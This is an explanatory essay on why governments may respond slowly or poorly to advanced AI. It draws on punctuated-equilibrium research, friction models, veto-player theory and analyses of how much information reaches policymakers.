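# Institutional inertia and low-bandwidth communication as obstacles to AI governance

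## The argument that governments will respond to AI too late

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public agencies and company practices meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many people who work on policy for these models fear that governments will respond to the risks too late, or with measures that do not fit the problem. They usually name two causes. One is institutional inertia, the tendency of organisations and rules to stay the same when circumstances change. The other is low-bandwidth communication, which means that too little information passes between technical experts, the public, and the officials and legislators who make the decisions.

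The worry that governments will respond too late to a new technology predates AI. Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its rules. AI has made the problem more acute, partly because people adopted it so quickly. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Conversational AI had more than a billion weekly users by July 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

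### The stages of a public response

A government that deals with a new problem has to get through five stages, and it can lose time at any of them.

Before a government can respond to a change caused by AI, somebody has to notice it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a warehouse where mobile robots take over moving goods while the same people go on picking and packing. Employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, so they don't show this change in the work.

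The problem then has to compete for a place on the agenda with everything else that legislators worry about. By mid-2026, 40 sitting members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed either artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or the loss of human control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The count of 40 comes from a 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

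Governments can also be slow to decide. The same post gives the example of DNA synthesis screening, under which firms that make DNA to order would check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. The measure is cheap, has had advocates for years, and is mentioned in the US government's AI Action Plan, but by mid-2026 the government had not made it compulsory.

Governments also take time to carry out their decisions. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 and August 2028.

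Finally, officials have to revise their policies as the technology changes. Some rules place extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers. A threshold that counts only training may therefore miss some of the models lawmakers meant to cover.

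The stages do not always occur in the same order. A legislature can act on a forecast before anyone has noticed a harm, and revision often sends a problem back to the agenda stage. But where one stage must wait for another, the delays add up.

### Bandwidth, latency, inertia and response time

People who complain that government is "slow" about AI may have any of several things in mind, and the remedies differ.

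Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries in a given time, and latency is how long a message takes to arrive. A hard drive sent by post has high bandwidth and high latency. Delivering 20 terabytes in two days averages roughly 900 megabits per second, faster than many home connections, but the recipient has nothing until the parcel arrives. A fire alarm has low bandwidth and low latency because it conveys a single fact immediately.

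AI policy relies on both detailed reports that take time to produce and quick warnings that contain little detail. The *International AI Safety Report* is of the first kind. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the February 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. When a developer phones a minister about one dangerous model, the minister learns quickly that something is wrong but learns very little about what to do.

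Response time is the time from the first sign of a problem to a measure that works in practice, and inertia is only one of the things that can lengthen it. A food-safety agency whose procedures have not changed in thirty years may still clear a contaminated product from the shelves in a day, because those procedures already cover the case. A new agency that can write whatever rules it likes will respond late if the first warning takes a year to reach it.

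Measuring how long governments take to respond to AI requires defining what counts as a response. Liu proposes calling a response "substantive" when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Under this definition, public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The test is useful but lenient, since a formal review can run for a long time before any company has to change what it does.

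Inertia also differs from unwillingness. A government that considers a rule and rejects it has noticed the problem and made a decision, so it is unwilling rather than slow. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes the policy analyst Dean Ball as taking the prospect of superhuman AI fairly seriously but preferring light regulation, because he expects hasty regulation to lock in bad rules. A government that followed this advice might be making a grave mistake, but faster procedures would not correct it. One way to tell the two obstacles apart is to ask how long a rule would take to pass if everyone in charge wanted it. An answer of a few weeks points to unwillingness, and an answer of three years points to inertia.

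Real cases are often mixed, and DNA screening may well be one. The head of CeSIA attributes the problem mostly to what policymakers believe, and roughly estimates that at least a third of those encountered in international forums had not reached even the lowest level of awareness of the largest risks. If so, some of what looks like unwillingness is a failure of communication. The CeSIA head admits to an interest here, since the think tank's business is to talk to policymakers.

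### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the pessimistic argument looks like this:

1. Serious harm could follow new AI capabilities within months or a few years.
2. Large institutions usually take years to respond.
3. Too little information reaches those who decide for the response to fit the problem.
4. Crises, faster procedures and better tools will not close the gap.
5. A late response is worse than an early mistaken one.

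Conclusion: the public response to advanced AI will fail.

Premises 1 and 2, about speed, imply that governments will respond late, and the premise about information implies that the response will fit poorly even if it comes on time. Premise 4 rules out the ways governments might avoid these problems. The argument also compares late action with mistaken action, because waiting would be the better policy if early rules did more damage than the delay.

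Official and expert bodies support the claims about speed. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The United Nations panel of 40 scientists, created by a 2025 General Assembly resolution, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two reports are not wholly independent. In the press release issued with the panel's report (United Nations, 2026), he said that capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt."

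Premise 1 is about rapid harm, however, which is not the same as rapid progress in capability. The closest evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* concerns biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. This shows how soon a new capability can become a concern. It is still unclear how many people could act on the help, since Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to judge how much material obstacles, such as obtaining what a weapon requires, still hold them back.

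There is less evidence that institutions are slow than the familiarity of the claim suggests. The United Nations panel writes that traditional policymaking has not kept pace, but it cites only one source, a project about what AI will look like in ten years. Big laws do take years, but institutions also act through regulators' guidance, court orders and emergency powers. Researchers would need to measure how long these take as well to know whether institutions as a whole are slow.

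The two reports agree closely about governments' limited access to information. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. The United Nations panel adds that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand and adapt to rapid change. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, highlights the panel's finding that the basic research needed for good rules is also lagging, so governments would lack some of the evidence they need even if communication improved.

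Here the official bodies disagree with the pessimists. After listing the ways in which measurement lags behind AI, the United Nations panel considers possible remedies, including more realistic tests, methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release. It concludes that the difficulty is "serious but not insurmountable," which contradicts premise 4, or at least the part about better tools. Bengio and colleagues do not predict failure either; they wrote their report to help policymakers act.

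The CeSIA head comes closer to premise 4, arguing that a crisis will not be enough by itself, because a frightening event moves people only if they already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly and can see an obvious next step. Yet the post calls for more advocacy, which would be pointless if nothing could close the gap. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a 2023 post, rejects the pessimistic view more completely. It argues that substantial regulation will probably come by default and that the real task is to make it good. It says that writers close to the AI-risk movement tend to assume instead that humanity will be "asleep at the wheel".

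António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, advocates premise 5. At the launch of the panel's report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The two expert reports are more even-handed and describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments may choose the wrong measure if they act before the evidence is in, but may act too late if they wait for it.

The bodies that people most often cite for the argument support its first three premises, in places only weakly, but do not go as far as its conclusion. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify, because it is about what *will* happen, while the premises are that harm *could* come within months and that institutions *usually* take years. Even if all five premises are true, they establish at most a substantial risk that some response to some serious harm will come too late. That risk might be enough to worry about if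 the harm cannot be undone.

### Comparing the two intervals

A second gap in the reasoning is the step from speed to danger. Even if AI changes every few months and institutions need years to respond, safeguards are not necessarily falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a paper on how AI could lead to catastrophe, explains why.

People who argue that governments will respond to AI too late compare the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use (*I*) with the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place (*R*). The worrying case is *I* < *R*. If *I* is three months and *R* is two years, for example, eight changes will arrive in the time one response takes.

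Whether those changes make anyone less safe depends on what they do. If a bank gives its AI systems read-only access to customer records, the systems still cannot alter those records after all eight upgrades, as long as the restriction holds. The existing rule already covers the new behaviour, so no new response is necessary to protect the records. The systems may still contribute to harm in other ways, for instance if an employee acts on a bad answer. Companies or regulators can also hold back a change until the safeguards are ready. This lengthens *I*, because *I* counts only changes that reach actual use.

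An institution can also work on several responses at once. An agency that needs two years for each rule can finish one every three months if it has eight teams with staggered starts. *R* is a kind of latency, and it does not determine how many responses an institution can complete in a year.

For safeguards to fall behind, something else has to be true. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, which in simplified notation is

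*G* = *A* − *K*

where *A* stands for the capabilities of AI systems that matter for safety and *K* for the capacity of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to keep those systems in check. The gap widens only when *A* grows faster than *K*, and the two time intervals do not settle that, because they leave out the size of each step. Say that each of the eight upgrades adds one unit to *A*, and that a broad law, when it takes effect after two years, adds ten units to *K*. The response was far slower than the changes, and the gap still ends up two units narrower than it began.

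The months in between also matter. If the old safeguards could absorb only five extra units, they would fall short from the sixth upgrade, in month 18, until the law took effect in month 24. Even a gap that never widens can be dangerous if the safeguards were inadequate from the start. The units here are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common scale for measuring *A* and *K*. They use the formula to keep the questions separate, not to calculate a risk.

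On their account, repeated lag becomes a concern when developers put consequential changes into use before anyone can assess or constrain the effects. Whether that happens has to be investigated case by case. The computing-power thresholds are a plausible example, since a rule that counts only the computing power used in training may not cover the new way of improving models. Anyone resting the argument on premises 1 and 2 would have to show that such cases are common, and that the capabilities existing rules don't cover are also the ones that could do serious harm.

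## Institutional inertia: why policy stands still and then jumps

Research supports the claim that large institutions usually take years to respond, although the studies measure how uneven change is more than how fast it is. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tracked how much government policies change from one year to the next. In most years they find almost no change, but occasionally they find a very large one, which they call a punctuation. A government that handled AI this way would do too little for years and then a great deal at once.

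*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) begins with the history of Social Security, the US public pension scheme. Congress set up the scheme's basic structure in 1939, and in 1940 it covered only 6% of the elderly. Over the next decade Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for expansion, advisory commissions supported it, and committees in both chambers held hearings and sent bills forward. Expansion would also have raised money for the war, because new members would pay contributions at once and draw pensions much later. But Congress passed only two very minor adjustments before August 1950, when Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the scheme had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year. It grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the year after that.

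Legislators knew about the problem long before 1950, so ignorance does not explain the eleven-year delay. Some of the delay came from unwillingness, since Republicans argued against expanding pensions to raise wartime revenue. Members also turned to other matters, introducing 54 bills on the subject in 1941 but only 17 in 1943. Whatever the state of opinion, both chambers and the president had to accept the same text.

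### Punctuated equilibrium theory

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a general explanation in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

In their account, a legislature cannot follow every subject at once, so it leaves most of them to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups. These specialists tend to share a favourable view of the policy's purpose, and as long as outsiders accept that view, they have little reason to interfere. Challenges meet resistance and fade (negative feedback). Change starts when the view loses credibility, or when critics take the subject to a different body, such as a court or a rival committee. New participants attract press coverage, which attracts more participants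 (positive feedback). Policy then changes fast until a new arrangement settles in, with its own specialists and accepted view.

Pesticides are the standard example. For decades Americans saw them as a marvel that would raise harvests and improve public health, and the government supported spraying on a huge scale. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, went back to the original data on press coverage and dated the turn against pesticides to 1957. An average of 93% of articles were favourable before that year and 29% afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which usually gets the credit for the change, came out five years later, in 1962.

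This part of the theory fits AI imperfectly, because few countries had a settled policy on general-purpose AI for specialists to defend. The later version explains inertia by the effort it takes to change policy, so it does not depend on specialists defending an existing one.

### Four costs and a formula

Jones and his co-authors use the word "friction" for the costs of turning new information into a decision. They distinguish four kinds:

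- Decision costs are the costs of reaching agreement, including the bargaining that a constitution forces on separate branches of government.
- Transaction costs come after the agreement, for example the cost of making sure that everyone complies.
- Information costs are the costs of finding out what one needs to know, once one wants to make a decision.
- Cognitive costs arise because attention is limited, so that people do not realise there is a decision to make.

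Decision and transaction costs make up institutional friction, and they depend heavily on an institution's rules. Cognitive friction comes from limited attention and exists wherever people make decisions. In AI governance, the time that the European Parliament and the member states spend agreeing on a text is a decision cost. A labour ministry whose statistics miss the robots in Liu's warehouse is an example of cognitive friction.

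Jones and colleagues describe an ideal institution without any friction by the formula

*R* = β*S*

where *S* is the strength of the signal from the outside world, *R* is the size of the response, and β says how much response each unit of signal produces. With a fixed cost *C*, the formula becomes

*R* = β*S* − *C*

and the institution does nothing until β*S* exceeds *C*. Suppose that β is 0.8 and *C* is 10:

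| Signal | Response without friction | Response with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 70 |

The formula gives negative numbers for the two weak signals (−6 and −0.4), which means the government does not respond. It responds only when the signal exceeds 12.5. Someone who watched this government while the signal rose from 5 to 12 would conclude that it was ignoring the problem, although the signal had more than doubled.

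A fixed cost explains why governments do nothing about weak signals and too little about strong ones, but not why they would ever do too much. Above a signal of 12.5, each further unit adds the same 0.8 to the response, which always stays below the frictionless one. A fixed cost alone therefore cannot produce a jump.

### How delay turns into a jump

Pressure can accumulate when a government carries over the signals it has ignored. For example, a problem might produce a signal of 4 every year, while a barrier of 10 blocks weaker signals without reducing stronger ones. The accumulated signal is 4 in the first year, 8 in the second and 12 in the third, when it exceeds the barrier. The government then responds to all 12 at once, and with β still at 0.8 the response is 9.6. This is three times what the third year's signal alone would justify, but it equals the total response of a frictionless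 government, which would have responded with 3.2 each year.

Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, simulated a system of roughly this kind for a million periods. They fed it random signals, most of them moderate, and it produced long quiet stretches with occasional leaps. When they removed the friction, the leaps disappeared. Even with friction, the simulation produced a smaller share of near-zero and very large changes than real US budgets show. They attributed the difference to factors the model left out, mainly limited attention and the tendency of political actors to follow one another.

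Institutional resistance may also weaken as the signal grows. Opponents of a measure can use every available rule to block it, but once public pressure is strong enough, some of them change sides and ask for more than the original sponsors did. In another set of simulations, Jones and Baumgartner let the response grow with the cube of the signal, so doubling the signal multiplies the response by eight. They admit that the cube is an arbitrary choice, but other steeply rising curves produce the same general pattern.

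Imitation can make attention jump without any build-up. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010) give the example of an opposition member of parliament who asks the government about road safety after a spectacular traffic accident. Other members have no new information about the roads, but they take the question as a sign that something important is happening and ask questions too. Attention can surge in this way even if the existing policy was adequate.

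A late AI law could therefore be too large or about right, depending on why legislators pass it. If they are responding to problems that built up over years of neglect, the law's size may match the size of those problems. There is less reason to expect a match if they pass it because everyone else is passing one.

### Measuring the jumps

Nobody can measure all the signals that reach a government, so researchers look at the pattern of its policy changes. A national government faces thousands of largely unrelated problems, and in a given year some get worse while others improve. The sum of enough independent changes follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with many moderate values and hardly any extreme ones. If governments responded in proportion to these problems, their policy changes should follow a bell curve as well.

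Kurtosis measures one kind of departure from the normal distribution, or bell curve. It is the average of each change's distance from the mean raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives rare large changes much more weight than small ones. A normal distribution scores 3. A budget that rises by 10% in half of all years and falls by 10% in the other half scores only 1. A budget that stays the same in 98 years out of 100, doubles once and falls to nothing once scores 50.

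Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for a range of US institutions, using 305,486 observations in total. For hearings, laws, executive orders and news stories, they sorted each year's items into 19 subjects and measured how much each subject's share had changed since the year before. For budgets they used yearly percentage changes in spending categories, and for elections the swing in the vote. They included the stock market as an institution with very little friction. The table lists the main series from the lowest friction they expected to the highest.

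| Series | Who has to agree | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Each trader decides alone | 7.63 |
| Presidential elections | Each voter decides alone | 5.85 |
| Senate elections | Each voter decides alone | 4.52 |
| House elections | Each voter decides alone | 3.67 |
| *New York Times* stories | Editors | 10.18 |
| Senate hearings | A committee | 28.42 |
| House hearings | A committee | 29.28 |
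| Executive orders | The president, after consulting agencies | 9.75 |
| Statutes | Both chambers and the president | 23.81 |
| Budget authority (permission to spend) | Both chambers and the president, within fixed routines | 85.29 |

Every series scores above 3. The broad groups follow the predicted order, with averages of about 6 for markets, elections and news, 23 for the policy process, and 72 for budgets. Within the groups, the scores match the prediction poorly. Hearings score above statutes, although a committee can arrange a hearing far more easily than Congress can pass a law. Executive orders score about the same as newspaper coverage, but were predicted to rank above hearings because the president must bring several departments along. Their low score would fit a simpler theory in which change is smoother when fewer people have to sign off.

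They then tried a second method, which fits a curve to the frequency of changes of each size and so depends less on a few extreme cases. By this measure, statutes were the most punctuated, followed by executive orders, hearings, and news coverage, as the theory predicts.

Budgets followed a power law, under which each doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor, so very large changes remain possible. All the other series followed an exponential curve, under which each fixed increase in size makes a change rarer by the same factor, so very large changes soon become negligibly rare. On an exponential curve, more large changes also mean fewer years of near-standstill, so only budgets combine extreme stability with extreme jumps. Jones and colleagues accept that this modifies their theory, and they suggest that lawmaking adapts better to new information than budgeting does.

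The figures for statutes also need care because they count the laws Congress passed on each subject but don't measure what those laws did. The 1950 expansion of Social Security and a technical correction would each count as one law.

### Evidence from other countries

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the pattern is peculiar to the United States, whose constitution deliberately makes legislation difficult. It used 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. Denmark has a single chamber and strong parties, while Belgium is a federation with two chambers and coalition governments. None of the series followed a normal distribution.

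They also used L-kurtosis, which is less affected by single extreme values than ordinary kurtosis. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12. Budgets scored 0.48 and 0.54 in the United States, 0.43 and 0.49 in Denmark, and 0.64 in Belgium. Scores differed more between stages of the policy process than between countries. Another study from 2009 found the power-law pattern in the national budgets of seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

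Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction rises step by step, from elections and news through lawmaking to budgets, but their L-kurtosis scores support only part of that. The US scores average 0.26 for elections and news, 0.26 for the lawmaking stages, and 0.51 for budgets. The Belgian scores rise modestly, from about 0.24 for elections and news to 0.30 for lawmaking, then jump for budgets, but the Belgian series contain only about ten yearly changes each. The studies therefore show convincingly that public spending changes in jumps. They give much weaker evidence that laws change in bigger jumps than newspaper coverage does, and most proposals for governing AI concern laws.

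### How far the findings hold up

Ordinary kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values, so Jones and his co-authors left out changes above 1,000%. In the 2009 data, bills introduced in the US Senate score 66 and bills introduced in the House score under 13, yet their L-kurtosis scores are almost the same (0.23 and 0.21). US budget authority scored 85 in the 2003 study, 66 in 2009 and 468 in 2014, as the researchers added years and changed what they excluded. All three scores are far above 3, but the difference between two high scores means little.

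The jumps may also come from outside events rather than from government itself. Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, ranked the yearly changes in US budget categories between 1947 and 2009 and counted the top and bottom 5% as punctuations. Disaster relief accounted for 26 of the 360 punctuations. Hurricane damage varies greatly from year to year, so even a government that responded in exact proportion to the damage would have a disaster budget that jumps. Social Security, where the number of pensioners changes slowly, had no punctuations, even when it was expanded in 1950.

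Epp and Baumgartner tested whether such categories produce the whole pattern by removing the nine most prone to short-lived jumps, including disaster relief and farm support. The L-kurtosis of the US budget fell only from 0.62 to 0.56, so most of the pattern remained. But they found that 38% of punctuations were at least half undone within four years. These punctuations look more like emergency spending than like the lasting shift in the pesticides case. Epp and Baumgartner also cite a British study by Peter John and Shaun Bevan in which about half of the apparent punctuations came from procedural changes or happened with almost no public attention. A count of large changes therefore overstates how often governments change direction.

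Baumgartner and Epp found that punctuations were about as common in a new president's first budget (10.12% of changes) as in later budgets (10.04%). Using a statistical model of similar data, Epp and Baumgartner found that large changes were rarer when the House was more polarised and more common when more agencies shared a budget category. Many agencies deal with AI, but the result about shared budget categories may not apply to regulation.

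Imitation between parties may also explain why political attention jumps, and Walgrave and Vliegenthart tried to separate its effect from that of friction. They used 10,555 questions that Belgian members of parliament put to the government in the 1990s, along with about 180,000 news items from nine Belgian media outlets. They predicted changes in each party's attention to each subject from the party's own past behaviour and the time since its last big surge, which stood for friction. They also used what the other parties had just done as a predictor, which stood for imitation. Then they measured how jumpy the part of the changes left unexplained was.

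Allowing for friction lowered the L-kurtosis of parliamentary attention by 41%, and allowing for imitation lowered it by 16%. For media attention, the reductions were 24% and 8%. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since adding imitation to a parliamentary model that already included friction lowered L-kurtosis only from 0.450 to 0.446. With everything included, L-kurtosis remained far above the normal level in both parliament and the media, so other causes must account for much of the jumpiness. The authors call their measures crude. A party that reacts a week late to the same event looks like an imitator, and the friction measure resets at the surges it is supposed to explain, which may exaggerate friction's share.

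The most serious limitation for the argument about AI is that kurtosis contains no information about time. Shuffling a budget's yearly changes does not affect the score. A high score is consistent with a government waiting for a decade and then overreacting, but it does not prove that this happened or show whether the wait lasted two years or twenty. Epp and Baumgartner acknowledge that the method loses the historical order of events, and they recommend keeping the older case histories alongside it.

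Findings about a whole government also don't transfer directly to a single policy area. Researchers expect a bell curve when they add up thousands of independent problems, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that this expectation does not apply to one area. AI could easily produce jumpy signals, such as a quiet year followed by three alarming models in a month, and a jumpy response to them would not by itself be a sign of inertia.

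### Veto players

The friction model represents the difficulty of reaching agreement as a single number. In his 2002 book *Veto Players*, George Tsebelis examined the sources of that difficulty. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change existing policy, and a veto point is a stage at which that consent can be refused. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players for ordinary laws, setting aside Congress's power to override a presidential veto by a two-thirds vote.

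Tsebelis argues that what these players want matters as much as how many of them there are. If the strictness of AI rules is scored from 0 to 10, the present rules might score 2. Each player prefers the option closest to its own ideal. If the House wants 8, it will accept any score above 2. If the president wants 4, he or she will accept only scores between 2 and 6, which are closer to 4 than the present rules are. So a bill between 2 and 6 can pass.

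If the Senate instead wants 1, it will accept only a result between 0 and 2. The other two reject anything in that range, so nothing can pass. If the Senate's ideal moves from 1 to 1.9, nothing can pass even though opinion has shifted in favour of regulation. If it moves to 5, every bill between 2 and 6 becomes possible again, and the rules may jump from 2 to nearly 6. This is another way policy can stand still and then jump, without accumulated pressure or imitation.

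Counting veto players can be misleading. A fourth body that wanted 7 would change nothing in this example, because it would accept everything that the House and the president can agree on. A country with four like-minded veto players may pass an AI law faster than a country with two that disagree sharply. The current rules matter too. If they are so lax that every player wants something stricter, a law can pass even with many veto players.

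The comparison of the United States, Denmark and Belgium doesn't test Tsebelis's theory, even though their legislative series look alike despite very different constitutions. A parliament could pass half as many laws as its neighbour and still spread its changes across subjects just as unevenly. Baumgartner and colleagues list the effect of veto players on punctuations as a question for future research.

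### Gridlock and path dependence

Gridlock occurs when people have taken up a problem but cannot get any solution past all the veto players. Inertia is broader, because a policy also stays as it is when nobody with power has noticed that circumstances have changed. Jones and colleagues add that gridlock is an incomplete description of US politics, because institutions that block change for years sometimes produce a great deal of it.

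Path dependence means that earlier choices make the alternatives harder to adopt, so an arrangement survives even though nobody would choose it today. Pensions are a well-known case. In many countries, the contributions of today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government switched to individual savings accounts, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and its own. Replacing every member of the legislature might end gridlock, but it would not remove the double payment.

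The budget and policy data offer slight evidence of this, since governments enter new fields in larger jumps than they leave old ones. Baumgartner and colleagues mention sunk costs, long-term commitments and agencies' attachment to established methods as reasons attention to a problem can outlast the problem.

AI rules could become path-dependent quite early. If a law sets its threshold by the computing power used in training, companies will build their record-keeping around that number and regulators will hire people who know how to check it. Switching to a better measure would then be harder than choosing it at the start. Dean Ball's worry that hasty regulation locks in bad rules reflects this danger. The same investments would also make it harder for a later government to abandon a good rule.

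## Bandwidth: how much information reaches those who decide

Even a legislature whose members all agreed would need to know what to do about AI. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that too little information reaches decision-makers for their response to fit the problem. They get their information from voters, the many offices and groups that compete for their attention, and the companies that build the models.

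### Elections

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, analyses democracy as a communication technology that has a bandwidth and a latency. Tang measures the bandwidth by how many bits each citizen can pass on to the community and to the people who make decisions. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a referendum question carries one bit. For a choice among *N* equally likely options, the formula is

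bits = log₂ *N*

A choice among four candidates for mayor carries two bits of information, and a choice among eight carries three. A citizen who chooses among eight candidates every four years sends the government an average of one bit every 16 months.

Tang compares communication between a government and its people to an internet connection with a fast download and almost no upload. The government's decisions affect people quickly, but people can send very little back. Tang thinks this leaves democracies unable to cope with dangers such as pandemics and AI-generated scams, where a government needs daily or even hourly information about what is happening.

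Three bits is the maximum, and most votes carry less, because a vote that others could have predicted adds little to what they knew. When the options are not equally likely, the average information is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each option and Σ means adding up over all of them. If a voter has a 90% chance of choosing one of the eight candidates, and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, the vote carries about 0.75 bits. In a two-party race, a loyal supporter who is 95% certain to back the usual party sends only 0.29 bits.

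Counting the votes loses more information. A million ballots with eight candidates contain up to three million bits, but officials reduce them to eight totals. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways for eight totals to sum to a million, so the national result carries at most about 127 bits. The totals don't include voters' reasons. If all the candidates hold the same position on AI, the winner can't tell from the result what voters want done about it.

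Tang's arithmetic is correct for ballots, but governments also learn in many other ways. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per character. On that estimate, a one-page letter to a legislator carries about 3,000 bits, a thousand times the three bits in a vote among eight candidates. A poll that asks 1,000 people 20 questions with four possible answers each can collect up to 40,000 bits. Parties hear complaints from their members, courts examine individual cases in detail, and journalists and lobbyists supply information every day.

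The number of bits is also a poor measure of a message's power. Voters can remove a government with a few bits each, while an official can throw away a 3,000-bit letter. Still, voting's low bandwidth matters a great deal to people who have no other channel, and access to the other channels is unequal. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, notes that people who work on innovation and national security have higher status and better access to government than civil society groups do. On complex subjects that few voters follow, officials and industry may settle policy among themselves. A government can therefore receive a huge amount of information about AI but very little from most of the people AI affects. Tang wants to widen the channel for ordinary citizens, as Taiwan has tried to do with online deliberation.

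### The attention bottleneck

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that the US government has too much information. Interest groups, think tanks, universities, citizens, and state and local agencies all offer it without being asked. Congress and the president also have bodies whose main job is to produce it, such as the Congressional Budget Office and the Central Intelligence Agency. Jones and Baumgartner regard sorting through too much information as a very different task from searching for information that is lacking.

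A government leaves most subjects to its specialists, who can deal with thousands at the same time. But a major change, such as a new law, usually needs the attention of the president, the cabinet or the whole legislature. They can take up only a few subjects at once, so the others have to wait.

Sending more information to decision-makers can delay their decisions. For example, a cabinet might have 60 hours a month for new problems, and need one hour to read each report and ten hours to settle the problem it describes. Reading more reports then leaves less time to settle problems.

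| Reports per month | Hours spent reading | Hours left for decisions | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With 60 reports, the ministers are very well informed but make no decisions. Real ministers avoid this by skimming or by having their staff read for them. The staff must then choose what to leave out, and they lose some detail each time they shorten a report.

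Jones and Baumgartner point out that competition for attention also changes how strong a warning must be to prompt action. A signal that leads to action when the agenda is nearly empty may not when it is full. A report on AI-assisted cyberattacks could fail only because it arrived in the same week as a banking crisis. This extends the friction model, in which the barrier to action was fixed, by making the barrier rise and fall with the number of other problems.

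Once an issue reaches senior decision-makers, they have to decide which sources to believe. A minister might hear from a developer that a model's safeguards work, from an academic who got around them in an afternoon, and from a trade union that has a different concern. Jones and Baumgartner observe that policymakers can give an aspect of a problem no weight for years, even when specialists know about it. In the 1950s, Americans associated nuclear power with progress, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. The change came partly from new facts and partly from the arguments of nuclear power's opponents.

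These findings are awkward for AI-safety groups that respond to official inaction by publishing more reports. Another report helps if it makes the sorting easier, for instance by settling a dispute between two earlier ones, but otherwise it gives officials more to sort.

A government can also get around the bottleneck by giving a specialist office the power to act alone. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office can investigate a developer without waiting for a slot on the European Parliament's agenda, although fixing a flaw in the rules themselves would still require one.

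Jones and Baumgartner are more hopeful than this account may suggest, because they think democracies do respond to information, though irregularly. Their evidence comes from the United States, where rival branches of government have reason to produce rival information. They suspect that more hierarchical systems produce less of it, so a shortage may be more common elsewhere.

### Whether Congress follows public discussion of AI

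Schiff tested whether public discussion of AI draws the attention of US policymakers. He collected 4.9 million messages with the hashtag #AI that the public posted on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019. He compared them with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to find messages that presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics, or competition between countries. A message could fit more than one of these categories, or none.

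If the public leads, Congress should post more about AI in weeks when the public does. Schiff tested this with a statistical model that accounts for the trend and week-to-week momentum. The table shows how much Congress's messages rose above their weekly average when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of typical fluctuation. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

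| Messages about AI | Share of public messages | Share of Congress's messages | Rise in Congress's messages | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 3.7% | 0.733 |

More public discussion of AI in general, and of innovation in particular, was associated with more attention from Congress. The reverse link was much weaker, with a similar rise in Congress's messages predicting only 2.4% more messages from the public. When Schiff included the newspaper articles in a model and looked for effects over the following weeks, public messages explained about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

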